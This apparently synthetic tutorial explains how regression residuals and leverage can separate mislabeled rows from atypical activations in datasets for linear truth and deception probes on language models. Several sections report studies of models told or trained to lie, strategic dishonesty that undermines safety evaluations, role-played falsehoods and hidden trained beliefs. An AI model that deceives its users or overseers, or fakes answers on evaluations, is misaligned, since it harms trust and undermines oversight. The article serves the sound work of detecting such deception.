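# Telling mislabeled prompts from atypical activations in probe datasets with residuals and leverage

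## Probe datasets and the two ways a row can be unusual

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal state. To build one, researchers run labeled texts through the model, record some of the numbers it computes, and fit a formula that predicts the label from those numbers. In AI safety, the property is often truth or deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual motive, that a model's outputs can look benign while its internal reasoning is misaligned, so a monitor that sees only the outputs will miss the problem.

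The training data for a probe usually contain some odd examples. A text may have the wrong label, or it may have the right label but be unlike anything else in the dataset. Regression statistics has a measure for each case. An example's *residual* measures how far its label is from the fitted prediction, while its *leverage* depends on how unusual its inputs are. Both measures apply to probes because the standard probe is a logistic regression, and statisticians have used them to check logistic regressions for more than forty years.

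### From a text to an activation vector

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation vector*, which is several thousand numbers long in the larger models. Most truth and deception probes read the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. (The name is unrelated to regression residuals.) A token's vector depends on the token and the text before it, so the vector at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

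A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model has four hundred activation vectors, but a probe usually takes one vector per text. Researchers first choose a layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used the earliest layer at which a probe did best on validation data, which for most probes was in the middle of the model. This leaves one vector per token, which a *pooling* rule reduces to one per text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares the common rules, which are taking the last token, averaging over tokens, and taking the maximum.

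In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use the activation vector over the period that ends a statement. They chose this position after an experiment in which they gave a model a false statement ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"), replaced its activation vectors one at a time with those from a true version about Toronto, and measured how far the model's output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The vectors that moved it included those over the statement's last word and closing punctuation, where Marks and Tegmark suspect the model stores a summary of the statement.

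Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, average over the tokens of the model's response instead. According to von Klinski and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their instruction-based probe on each token separately. A *row* of probe data is one activation vector x together with its label y. Last-token reading and averaging produce one row per prompt, but token-by-token training produces many rows that share a label, so a single labeling mistake mislabels all of that prompt's rows.

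When a trained linear probe is applied, the average of its token scores equals its score on the average vector, which is how *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines a mean-pooled probe. But in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token did worse in every case when the score was the maximum over all tokens. The paper notes that vectors at intermediate tokens have their own averages and spread. A vector is therefore unusual only relative to a particular layer and reading position. When Marks and Tegmark read the last word instead of the period, the vectors sometimes clustered by that word, with all statements ending in "China" together whether true or false.

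### Fitting the probe

The probe has one weight for each coordinate of x. Its *logit* for a row is the weighted sum

η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and its *fitted probability* that y = 1 is

p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3.9 gives 0.98, and a logit of −3.9 gives 0.02. Many probes add a constant to η, but Marks and Tegmark center their data and omit the constant.

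Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that minimize the total *log loss* over all rows. A row's loss is −log p̂ if its recorded label is 1 and −log(1 − p̂) if its recorded label is 0. If p̂ = 0.98, the loss is 0.02 for a recorded label of 1 and 3.9 for a recorded label of 0. One row whose label contradicts a confident prediction can therefore add as much to the total as about two hundred rows that fit well, so the fitting procedure will shift the weights to reduce that row's loss.

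Log loss alone does not settle the weights when activation vectors have more coordinates than the dataset has rows, as they often do. Some set of weights will then almost always separate the 1s from the 0s perfectly, wrong labels included. Doubling those weights pushes every fitted probability closer to its label, so the loss keeps falling and the weights grow without limit. An *L2 penalty* prevents this by adding a charge for the size of the weights. The probe minimizes

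Σ −[y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)] + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_d²),

where the sum runs over the rows and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ gives smaller weights and more cautious probabilities.

Published values of λ vary. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses λ = 10 in its reproduction of the Goldowsky-Dill probe, while Natarajan and colleagues chose λ = 1 after a search. These values are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. For instance, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) averages the log loss over N rows and adds α times the squared weights, so its α corresponds to λ/(2N) in the formula above.

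Before fitting, researchers usually *standardize* the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training rows and dividing by its standard deviation. The penalty makes this necessary, because a coordinate with values in the hundreds needs only a tiny weight to affect η and would barely be penalized, while a coordinate with values in the hundredths would be penalized heavily for the same effect. New texts are standardized with the training means and standard deviations. Standardization treats each coordinate separately, so it doesn't remove correlations between coordinates. A row can have an ordinary value on every coordinate but a combination of values far from that of any other row.

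### A truth dataset and a deception dataset

Marks and Tegmark built several sets of short statements that are plainly true or plainly false. The best known, called *cities*, has 1,496 rows, all from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." The cities come from a public list and have more than 500,000 inhabitants. Marks and Tegmark dropped city-states and any city that shares its name with another on the list. Each remaining city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. A sample row:

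- **Text:** "The city of Baghdad is in China."
- **x:** the activation vector over the final period
- **y:** 0, for false

Other sets in the collection follow the same plan with Spanish translations, comparisons of numbers, and negated versions ("is not in").

The deception dataset of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues works by contrasting instructions. The model receives an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive, and the researchers then insert a true fact as its reply, the same fact in both cases. Natarajan and colleagues give the wording of the default pair: "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world," and the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest." The probe reads the reply only up to its last five tokens, so that the text breaks off before the fact is complete and could still end in a truth or a lie. In the one-row-per-prompt version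 of Natarajan and colleagues, a sample row looks like this:

- **Text:** the deceptive instruction, followed by the reply "The blue whale is the…"
- **x:** the average activation vector over those reply tokens
- **y:** 1, for deceptive

The paired row has the honest instruction, the same reply and y = 0. These datasets can be small. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rebuilt the design from 306 true facts and worded the instructions themselves.

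In *cities*, y records whether the statement is true, but in the instruction pairs no statement is false, and y records whether "the instruction was deceptive" (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026). The difference showed up when Von Klinski and colleagues applied an instruction-pair probe to answers from a model playing characters such as a flat-earther. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen false one. The score was 0.86 when honest answers were given under an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones under the character's prompt, but it fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, when both were given under the character's prompt. Checking a label in such a dataset therefore means checking whether the row really had the recorded instruction, which is a narrower question than whether anyone lied.

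### Is x unusual, and does y fit x?

A row in either dataset can be unusual because its activation vector x is atypical of the dataset, or because its label y doesn't fit x, given how labels relate to activations in the rest of the data. A row can be unusual in one of these ways or both.

Suppose that *cities* contained the statement "The city of Paris is in France" with the label 0 (false). The statement follows the template and names a famous city, and its activation vector should lie in the middle of several hundred vectors from true statements of the same form. Only the label is wrong, and a probe that had learned the pattern from the other rows would give the statement a high probability of being true.

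Now suppose the dataset contained the Icelandic sentence "Borgin París er í Frakklandi," which makes the same claim, with the correct label 1. Its vector would probably be far from the others, since every other row is an English sentence from one template. An entry in a data format, such as a line of code that pairs "Paris" with "France," would probably stand out too. Marks and Tegmark did not test foreign languages, but they found that a statement's surface form affects its activations regardless of whether it is true. In the smallest model they plotted, statements about numbers clustered by whether they contained the word "eighty," and sets of negated statements were separate from their affirmative counterparts.

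The Paris row needs a new label, but the Icelandic row should stay unchanged because it may be the only evidence in the dataset about statements of its kind.

The two kinds of unusual row can also look alike. Suppose *cities* contained a single negated statement, "The city of Paris is not in Japan," correctly labeled 1. Marks and Tegmark found that in one model the direction separating true from false statements in *cities* was roughly at right angles to the corresponding direction in the negated set. They suggest that a probe trained only on affirmative statements may partly pick up something like "these two names belong together," which goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Such a probe could assign the Japan row a low probability of being true. Its label, though correct, would then disagree with the prediction as much as the mislabeled Paris row's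 label does. The two rows differ in the position of x, so checking labels alone is not enough.

Pregibon (1981) drew this distinction in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, warning that a logistic regression is "extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme points in the design space." The responses are the labels y and the design space contains the input vectors x, so the mislabeled Paris row is an outlying response and the Icelandic row is an extreme point. He built measures to detect both from quantities that the fitting already produces, so they require very little extra computation.

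Pregibon used a far smaller dataset, which the manual for the statistics package SAS reproduces in *Example 39.4*. It contains 39 tests of whether blood vessels in the skin of the fingers narrowed, depending on the rate and volume of the air a person breathed in. With only two inputs, an analyst can plot all 39 tests and see which ones are unusual, which isn't possible with 1,496 points in several thousand dimensions. Pregibon also analyzed plain maximum likelihood, which is log loss without a penalty, so his measures need some adapting for a probe.

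Most papers on probes report one summary figure, such as accuracy, the share of rows whose fitted probability falls on the same side of 0.5 as the label. Wrong labels barely change it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) estimates, from random samples that a language model relabeled, that 0.74 percent of the labels in its deception data are wrong. In a dataset the size of *cities*, that would be about eleven rows. A probe that classified every statement correctly would score 99.3 percent against the recorded labels, and few people would investigate a gap of 0.7 percentage points.

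Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of unusual row. If a probe scores 99 percent on 1,000 rows it was not trained on, the ten misses could be ordinary prompts that it classified correctly but that have wrong labels, or they could be correctly labeled statements in rare formats, a whole class of text on which the probe fails. Accuracy on the training rows is even less informative, because a weakly penalized probe with more weights than rows can fit the wrong labels too. Accuracy also counts each unusual row as one hit or one miss, regardless of how far that row pulled the weights towards itself during fitting.

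## Residuals: when the label disagrees with the probe

A residual measures how far the probe's prediction is from a row's label, while accuracy records only whether the two match. Residuals can therefore identify the rows whose labels conflict most with the probe.

In linear regression, an outcome can be extreme by itself, such as an income of ten million in a sample of schoolteachers. A course reading from the University of Vermont points out that this can't happen in logistic regression, where y is always 0 or 1. A label can be unusual only relative to the prediction for its row. The textbook section *Outliers* describes two such cases: a label of 1 where p̂ is very low, and a label of 0 where p̂ is very high.

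A *vertical outlier* is a row with an ordinary activation and a large residual. The name comes from plots of y against x, where such a point is horizontally in the middle of the data but too high or too low. The mislabeled Paris row in *cities* is a vertical outlier. The correctly labeled Japan row has an unusual activation, so it would not be a vertical outlier even with a large residual.

### Raw, Pearson and deviance residuals

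The *raw residual* is y − p̂. Suppose a probe gives the Paris row a fitted probability of 0.98. Its raw residual is −0.98 with the wrong label, 0, and would be 0.02 with the correct label, 1. Raw residuals always lie between −1 and 1, so the worst conflicts between label and probe get nearly equal values. For a label of 0, fitted probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 give raw residuals of −0.98 and −0.998, although the probability of that label under the probe is 1 in 50 in the first case and 1 in 500 in the second.

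The *Pearson residual* divides the raw residual by the standard deviation of a 0/1 outcome that has probability p̂:

r = (y − p̂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)).

At p̂ = 0.98 the standard deviation is 0.14, so the Paris row has a Pearson residual of −0.98/0.14 = −7.0 with the wrong label and 0.02/0.14 = 0.14 with the correct one. At p̂ = 0.998 the wrong label would give a residual of −22.3.

The *deviance residual* starts from the log loss instead:

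d = ±√(−2[y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)]),

with a plus sign for a label of 1 and a minus sign for a label of 0. The bracket is the log of the probability that the probe gives to the recorded label. For the Paris row, d is −√(−2 log 0.02) = −2.80 with the wrong label and √(−2 log 0.98) = 0.20 with the correct one. The square of d is twice the row's log loss. As Breheny notes in *GLM Residuals and Diagnostics*, the squares add up to −2 times the log-likelihood, so fitting a probe without a penalty means minimizing the sum of squared deviance residuals, much as linear regression minimizes the sum of squared raw residuals.

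When the label is on the wrong side of the probe's boundary, the gap between the Pearson and deviance residuals grows quickly as the probe becomes more confident. The odds p̂/(1 − p̂) equal e^η, where η is the logit, so the Pearson residual is −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = −e^(η/2) for a label of 0 and e^(−η/2) for a label of 1. For a label on the wrong side, its size is therefore exp(|η|/2). The deviance residual has size √(2 log(1 + e^|η|)), which is close to √(2|η|) once |η| is above about 3.

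| Size of the logit, label on the wrong side | Probability given to the recorded label | Size of Pearson residual | Size of deviance residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.7 | 2.06 |
| 3.9 | 0.02 | 7.0 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 20.1 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 148 | 4.47 |

### The same ranking on different scales

Let q be the probability the probe assigns to the recorded label. The raw residual then has size 1 − q, the Pearson residual √((1 − q)/q), and the deviance residual √(−2 log q). All three sizes fall as q rises, as does the log loss, −log q, so sorting rows by any of the four gives the same order. A researcher who has saved each row's loss, without the penalty term, can therefore review labels from the highest loss down without computing residuals.

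Buzas (2023), in *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression*, proves a more general version, in which every loss that depends only on a row's *margin* is a function of its squared Pearson residual. The margin is the logit, with its sign reversed when the label is 0, so it is positive when the probe's prediction matches the label. Buzas uses this result to explain that exponential loss, the basis of the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, is sensitive to outliers because minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the sum of squared Pearson residuals. The mislabeled Paris row would add 49 to that sum, but only 7.8 to the sum of squared deviance residuals.

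Pearson and deviance residuals put the rows in the same order, so the choice between them matters only for cut-offs and plots. On a Pearson plot, a single residual of 148 stretches the axis so far that the other residuals look flat, while the deviance scale keeps all the rows readable. A row's label and logit determine its residual, so when either residual is plotted against the logit, all rows labeled 1 lie on one curve and all rows labeled 0 on another. Dunn and Smyth (1996), in *Randomized Quantile Residuals*, warn that these curves distract from any real pattern.

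The University of Virginia Library found the same kind of lines in a model of deaths in intensive care, and got a more useful plot by grouping patients of the same age and state of consciousness. Probe rows can seldom be grouped this way, because two different prompts almost never produce identical activation vectors.

Dunn and Smyth add a small amount of randomness instead. For a label of 0 they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 − p̂, and for a label of 1 they draw it between 1 − p̂ and 1. The residual is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction u of the area to its left. If the fitted probabilities are right, these residuals follow a normal distribution, so a plot of them can reveal a fault in the probe as a whole. Dunn and Smyth plot four sets of draws and ignore any pattern that doesn't recur. The residuals are less suitable for ranking rows, because the order depends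 partly on chance. The mislabeled Paris row would always get a value below −2.05, but a row with p̂ = 0.6 and a label of 0 could get −3.09 if u happened to be 0.001.

### Dividing by √(1 − h)

A row's own label helps to determine the weights, and so pulls the row's prediction towards itself. *Leverage*, written h, measures this pull. According to Rodríguez, in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, the variance of the raw residual is approximately (1 − h) times the variance of y, so Pearson residuals vary less than their formula assumes. The standardized versions correct for this:

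standardized Pearson = r / √(1 − h), standardized deviance = d / √(1 − h).

The correction is negligible for most rows in a small model. In the University of Virginia Library's intensive-care data, it changes one patient's Pearson residual from −0.594 to −0.601. At a leverage of 0.75, it would double the residual. These formulas assume an unpenalized probe. High-dimensional probes also shrink their training residuals by more than the correction restores.

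Pearson and deviance residuals can rank rows differently after standardization, even if they agreed before it. Suppose two rows are labeled 0, row A with p̂ = 0.98 and leverage h = 0.02, and row B with p̂ = 0.94 and h = 0.5. Before standardization, A has the larger residual in magnitude on both scales. Afterwards, A still has the larger Pearson residual (−7.1, compared with −5.6 for B), but B has the larger deviance residual (−3.4, compared with −2.8 for A).

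Breheny generally prefers the standardized deviance residual because it is more symmetric. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* describes a compromise, the *likelihood residual*. Its square is h times the squared standardized Pearson residual plus (1 − h) times the squared standardized deviance residual. This square estimates how much the fit would improve if the row were deleted. Row B's likelihood residual is −4.6.

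### Why cut-offs of 2 and 3 mislead

Analysts often flag residuals larger than 2 or 3. Rodríguez suggests a closer look at any row with a residual above 2, and the University of Virginia Library prefers deviance residuals below about 3. These cutoffs come from linear regression with normal errors, where about 5 percent of standardized residuals exceed 2 in absolute value and about 0.3 percent exceed 3.

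Breheny points out that Pearson residuals have mean 0 and variance 1 when the true probabilities replace the fitted ones, but their distribution can be far from normal. For a row with a true probability of 0.98, the Pearson residual is 0.14 in 98 percent of cases and −7.0 in the other 2 percent. The spread of deviance residuals varies from row to row, with a standard deviation of 0.42 for a row with probability 0.98 and 1.18 for a row with probability 0.5. SAS gives no cut-offs because the distributions of these diagnostics are generally unknown, and *Outliers* calls its own cut-off of 2.5 arbitrary.

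Each cut-off corresponds to an exact limit on the probability of the recorded label. A Pearson residual is larger than c when that probability is below 1/(1 + c²), and a deviance residual is larger than c when it is below e^(−c²/2).

| Cut-off | Pearson flags a label with probability below | Deviance flags a label with probability below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.135 |
| 2.5 | 0.138 | 0.044 |
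| 3 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

A cut-off of 3 is thus stricter on the deviance scale, where the probe's probability for the recorded label must be about nine times lower to reach it. The mislabeled Paris row is flagged by its Pearson residual of −7.0 but not by its deviance residual of −2.80. The table also shows that if a heavy penalty keeps every fitted probability between 0.1 and 0.9, no Pearson residual can exceed 3 in absolute value, so no row is flagged, however many labels are wrong.

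Adding up the residuals doesn't supply the missing reference distribution. Textbooks sometimes compare the sum of squared residuals with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of rows minus the number of weights. *Randomized Predictive P-values* (2017) objects that the usual justification requires a fixed number of squares, but every new row adds another. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression*, explains that the approximation works when many rows share the same inputs and fails when each row has its own. In probe data each row has its own inputs, and with 1,496 rows and several thousand weights, the degrees of freedom would even be negative.

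### Counting the large residuals a sound probe should produce

A probe is *calibrated* if its fitted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among rows with p̂ = 0.98, 98 percent have a recorded label of 1. The other 2 percent have a label of 0 and a Pearson residual of −7.0. A calibrated probe with 1,000 rows at p̂ = 0.98 should therefore produce about 20 residuals of −7.0. If the residuals followed a standard normal distribution, we would expect about three beyond ±3 and none near ±7.

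Large residuals are also common in data with reliable labels. In the intensive-care data, the largest deviance residual, 2.44, belongs to a patient who died despite a fitted risk of 5 percent, which is not evidence of a clerical error. *Outliers* likewise says that large residuals need not mean anything is wrong with the model, since some people are very unlike the others.

A more useful comparison is between the number of large residuals and the number that the fitted probabilities imply. Let m be the smaller of p̂ and 1 − p̂, which is the probability of the less likely label. With a Pearson cut-off of 3, a row can be flagged only if m is below 0.1, and the chance that it will be is m. The expected number of flags is

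E = Σ m, summed over the rows with m < 0.1,

and the standard deviation of the count is √(Σ m(1 − m)) over the same rows. For another cut-off, the limit of 0.1 changes to the matching value in the table above. The fitted probabilities should come from a probe that did not train on the rows in question.

Suppose a dataset the size of *cities* has 1,000 rows with m = 0.02, 400 rows with m = 0.005, and 96 rows with m = 0.3. The expected number of flags is 20 + 2 + 0 = 22, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A count of 24 would be unremarkable, but 60 would be about eight standard deviations too many, so either some labels or the probabilities would be wrong. The count doesn't identify which of the 60 rows account for the excess.

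The standard deviation assumes that rows are independent, which probe rows often aren't. *Cities* has two rows for each city, and training on individual tokens can create dozens of rows that share one label. One unusual prompt can then add several flags, so the number of flags varies more than the standard deviation suggests. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) dealt with the same problem by keeping the correct and incorrect versions of each medical fact together when they resampled their data to estimate uncertainty.

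A count that matches expectation doesn't show that the labels are correct either, because calibration is measured against the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. If 1 percent of labels were wrong at random, a probe calibrated to those labels would give almost no row a probability above 0.99, and its expected count would include the mislabeled rows.

### Overconfidence and class imbalance

An *overconfident* probe has fitted probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Suppose every label is correct, but only 80 percent of the rows with p̂ = 0.98 have a label of 1. Then 1,000 such rows produce 200 Pearson residuals of −7.0, instead of the 20 expected if the probabilities were accurate. If the probe has no constant term, doubling all its weights doubles every logit and squares the magnitude of every Pearson residual, so −7.0 becomes −49. The deviance residual changes only from −2.80 to −3.95,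 but this still takes it past a cut-off of 3 in magnitude.

Mishra and colleagues found severe miscalibration in L2-penalized logistic probes that classified medical statements as correct or incorrect. They measured it by *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts rows into ten bins by fitted probability and averages the gap between each bin's mean probability and its share of rows with label 1. The average ECE across four language models and four writing styles was 0.341, far above the conventional limit of 0.05 for good calibration. The probes classified only about 70 percent of held-out textbook-style statements correctly, so gaps this large suggest many fitted probabilities were far too extreme. A residual cut-off would have flagged a great many correctly labeled rows.

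Other probes are much better calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports ECEs between 0.000 and 0.010. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe that predicted whether a model's forecasts would prove correct had an ECE of 0.044 on familiar material, but 0.064 and 0.140 on questions from two new sources. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples, logistic regression was better calibrated than small neural networks. Each probe therefore needs its own check for overconfidence, and another for any unfamiliar kind of text.

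The usual fix is to adjust the fitted probabilities on held-out rows. Mishra and colleagues reduced the average ECE to 0.135 with *Platt scaling*, which passes the probe's scores through a fitted logistic curve. If the adjustment only multiplies all logits by one positive number, it changes only the expected counts, not the ranking of rows.

The pattern of excess flags can help separate overconfidence from label error. If 1 percent of labels are wrong at random and the probe is otherwise sound, the share of rows labeled 0 rises from 2 percent to about 3 percent at p̂ = 0.98, and from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent at p̂ = 0.999. The increase is roughly one percentage point in both groups. If instead all labels are correct but every logit is twice as large as it should be, the shares become 12.5 percent and 3.1 percent, so the excess is larger among the less confident rows. Comparing expected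 and observed counts in groups of similar p̂, as in the Hosmer–Lemeshow test that Rodríguez describes, would show the difference, provided each group has enough rows.

Class imbalance creates large residuals in a well-calibrated probe too. If 95 percent of rows have label 1, a row whose activation carries no information about the label should get p̂ = 0.95. Its Pearson residual is 0.23 if its label is 1 and −4.4 if its label is 0. Correctly labeled rows from the rare class then fill the top of the review list, while a rare-class row mislabeled as common may have a small residual and go unnoticed. *Cities* and the honest–deceptive instruction pairs avoid this because their labels are balanced, but deception data collected from ordinary model use may contain very few deceptive rows.

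Ranking each class separately and computing an expected count for each recorded label keep the rare class from dominating the list. The expected count for label 0 is the sum of 1 − p̂ over the rows where a 0 would be flagged, and for label 1 it is the sum of p̂ over the rows where a 1 would be flagged.

Some researchers handle class imbalance by giving rare-class rows more weight in the loss. In the example above, equal total weight for the two classes would move the uninformative row to p̂ = 0.5 and give it a residual of magnitude 1 under either label. The fitted probabilities would then describe a balanced dataset instead of the real one, so expected counts computed from them would be wrong. Adding the log of the ratio of label-1 rows to label-0 rows, here log 19 = 2.9, to each logit approximately restores the probabilities for the real dataset.

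## What counts as a wrong label in a truth or deception dataset

A large residual means that a label and a probe disagree, but either could be wrong. The mislabeled Paris row was an easy case because Paris is in France, the model has learned that it is, and nobody told the model to claim otherwise. In many rows of truth and deception data, the facts, what the model has learned, and what it was told to claim do not all agree, so a label can be right about one of them and wrong about another.

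### Four targets for a label

The *target* of a dataset is the property its labels should record. In *cities*, the target is whether the statement is actually true, so a true statement gets a 1 regardless of what any model believes. Labels can instead record the model's belief, meaning what the model represents as true. In the instruction pairs, the labels record what the researchers told the model to do. Labels can also record what the model did or intended, such as whether it lied or meant to mislead.

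Whether a model lied depends on what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so researchers infer it from behavior. Von Klinski and colleagues ask the model each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt, with some randomness in sampling, and treat a consistent answer as its *default belief*.

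The correct label for a hard case depends on the target:

| Row | Fact in the world | Model's belief | Instruction | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that was true when the model was trained and is now false | false | true | none | nothing (researchers supplied the text) |
| A popular myth that the model shares | false | true | none | nothing (researchers supplied the text) |
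| A correct answer from a model told to lie | true | true | deceive | answered honestly |
| "The Earth is flat," from a model playing a flat-earther | false | false by default, unclear in character | play the character | stated a falsehood, intent unclear |
| A useless recipe from a model told to fake a dangerous one | false | false | deceive | misled the reader |

Whether such a row gets a large residual depends on which of these properties the probe tracks. The probe may track a different property from the one the labels record.

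### Ambiguous, outdated and mistaken statements

Marks and Tegmark's rule against shared city names removed much of the ambiguity in *cities*, but a city could still be included if its namesake was too small for their list. Suppose the random draw had assigned the United States as the wrong country for Birmingham, England. "The city of Birmingham is in the United States" would then have the label 0, although there is a Birmingham in Alabama. If the model's activations reflect both readings, p̂ may be near 0.5 and the Pearson residual near −1, which no cut-off would flag. If the words "United States" make the activations reflect only the Alabama reading, the residual will be large. Changing the label to 1 would not help in either case. The sentence has no single correct label, so it needs to be reworded or removed.

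In deception data, a correct answer can also be mislabeled as a lie when a question has several right answers and the dataset doesn't list them all. Before building their set of prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues had a language model remove trivia questions whose listed answers were wrong or not unique.

An outdated statement can have a wrong label and a small residual. Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, when it became Astana again. A dataset written in 2021 would correctly label "The capital of Kazakhstan is Nur-Sultan" as 1. A model whose training text ends in 2021 would represent the statement as true, so its probe would fit that label well. Changing the label to 0 makes it correct today but creates a large residual. More generally, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model can be wrong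 about an event because of its knowledge cutoff, and they wouldn't expect a detector to notice such an honest mistake.

Misconceptions raise the same problem. Suppose a small model has learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the probe gives that statement p̂ = 0.95. The correct label, 0, has a Pearson residual of −4.4. That label should stay if the target is the fact, but should become 1 if the target is the model's belief. If the model hasn't learned an answer, p̂ is more likely to be near 0.5, with no flag. Residuals can expose a labeler's factual error only where the model has learned the correct answer. If the labeler believed the myth too, the label would be 1, the residual would be small, and the error would go unnoticed.

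Cooney et al. and von Klinski et al. both deal with this by discarding questions that the model answers wrongly under a neutral prompt. On the remaining questions, the model's default belief matches the facts, so the same label is correct for both. However, such data can't be used to tell whether a probe tracks the facts or the model's belief.

### Models told or trained to lie

A model told to lie sometimes gives the right answer anyway. If the target is the instruction, "deceptive" is still the correct label for that row, but it is wrong if the target is what the model did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for how often the two labels match. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, the share of matching rows is

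½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. A model that lies in 2 percent of cases under the honest instruction and 70 percent under the deceptive one gives a match of 84 percent. Used as a record of lying, 16 percent of the instruction labels would be wrong.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tests whether a probe can pick out such rows. The researchers took math problems that each model could solve in a harmless wording, reworded them around harmful topics, and told the model to answer deceptively. Some answers were newly wrong, and others were correct despite the instruction. The researchers then tested whether a probe trained on instruction pairs could separate the two groups. Its F1 score, which combines the share of deceptive answers caught with the share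 of flagged answers that were deceptive, was 0.96 for QwQ-32B but only 0.08 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. In QwQ-32B, a correct answer labeled "deceptive" would therefore tend to have a large residual, and its label should change if the probe is meant to detect deceptive answers rather than instructions to deceive.

These scores come from the best layer for each model, which inflates them, and some of the newly wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes. The probe's score was also averaged over the model's written reasoning, which often includes explicit statements of intent to deceive. Probes did much worse on a similar test in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, where they had to distinguish compliance from noncompliance under an instruction worded differently from those in training. Only two of the five wordings produced enough rows of both kinds, and their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

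The label "lie" may also be wrong for models that researchers have trained to lie. Someone who fine-tunes a model to claim that the sky is green might label each such claim a lie, but Cooney and colleagues point out that the model may have come to believe the claim or may have learned to produce it as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of openly available models with trained-in hidden behaviors and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

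One such family consists of models trained to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing it. Cooney and colleagues tested for the belief indirectly, for instance by requesting a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier model trained to believe the user was female assumed a man 23 percent of the time. Their own versions, built on two newer models, used the intended gender in 60 and 78 percent of cases. Even a perfectly trained model would score below 100 percent, because the user's gender is relevant to the questions but not required to answer them.

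They then kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and ran several lie detectors on them. The instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52, close to chance, on these trained lies. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of the labels may still be wrong. But the same probe was also near chance when a prompt, instead of training, made the original model hide the user's gender. The probe's failure to generalize therefore explains the result better than label error does, so large residuals on these rows would not be a good reason to relabel them.

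### Role-played falsehoods

MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, pressures models to contradict something they know or have been told. In an example that Smith and colleagues discuss, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, surrounded by descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model meant to mislead anyone, because it seems to have treated the prompt as fiction. When they told Gemini to stop role-playing after MASK prompts, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

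A prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen, another company's model, had a more lasting effect. Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, and Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity. If they are right, Gemini's statement "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie, because Gemini believed it.

Smith and colleagues also describe wrong answers that were deliberate but hardly deceptive. In an early version of one dataset, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology with a single letter and was told that a correct answer would help build a weapon. Wrong answers to questions that the model could otherwise answer received the label "deceptive." Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The label is defensible in these cases if it means that the model knowingly gave a false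 answer, but it should change if it means that the model intended to mislead, because the model immediately disclosed what it had done.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie without reference to intent. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's default belief, even when it agrees with the character the model is playing, because users receive the same false content either way. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC was 0.44 when honest and false answers both followed the character's prompt, so many rows of this kind would have large residuals even though their labels are correct and should not be changed.

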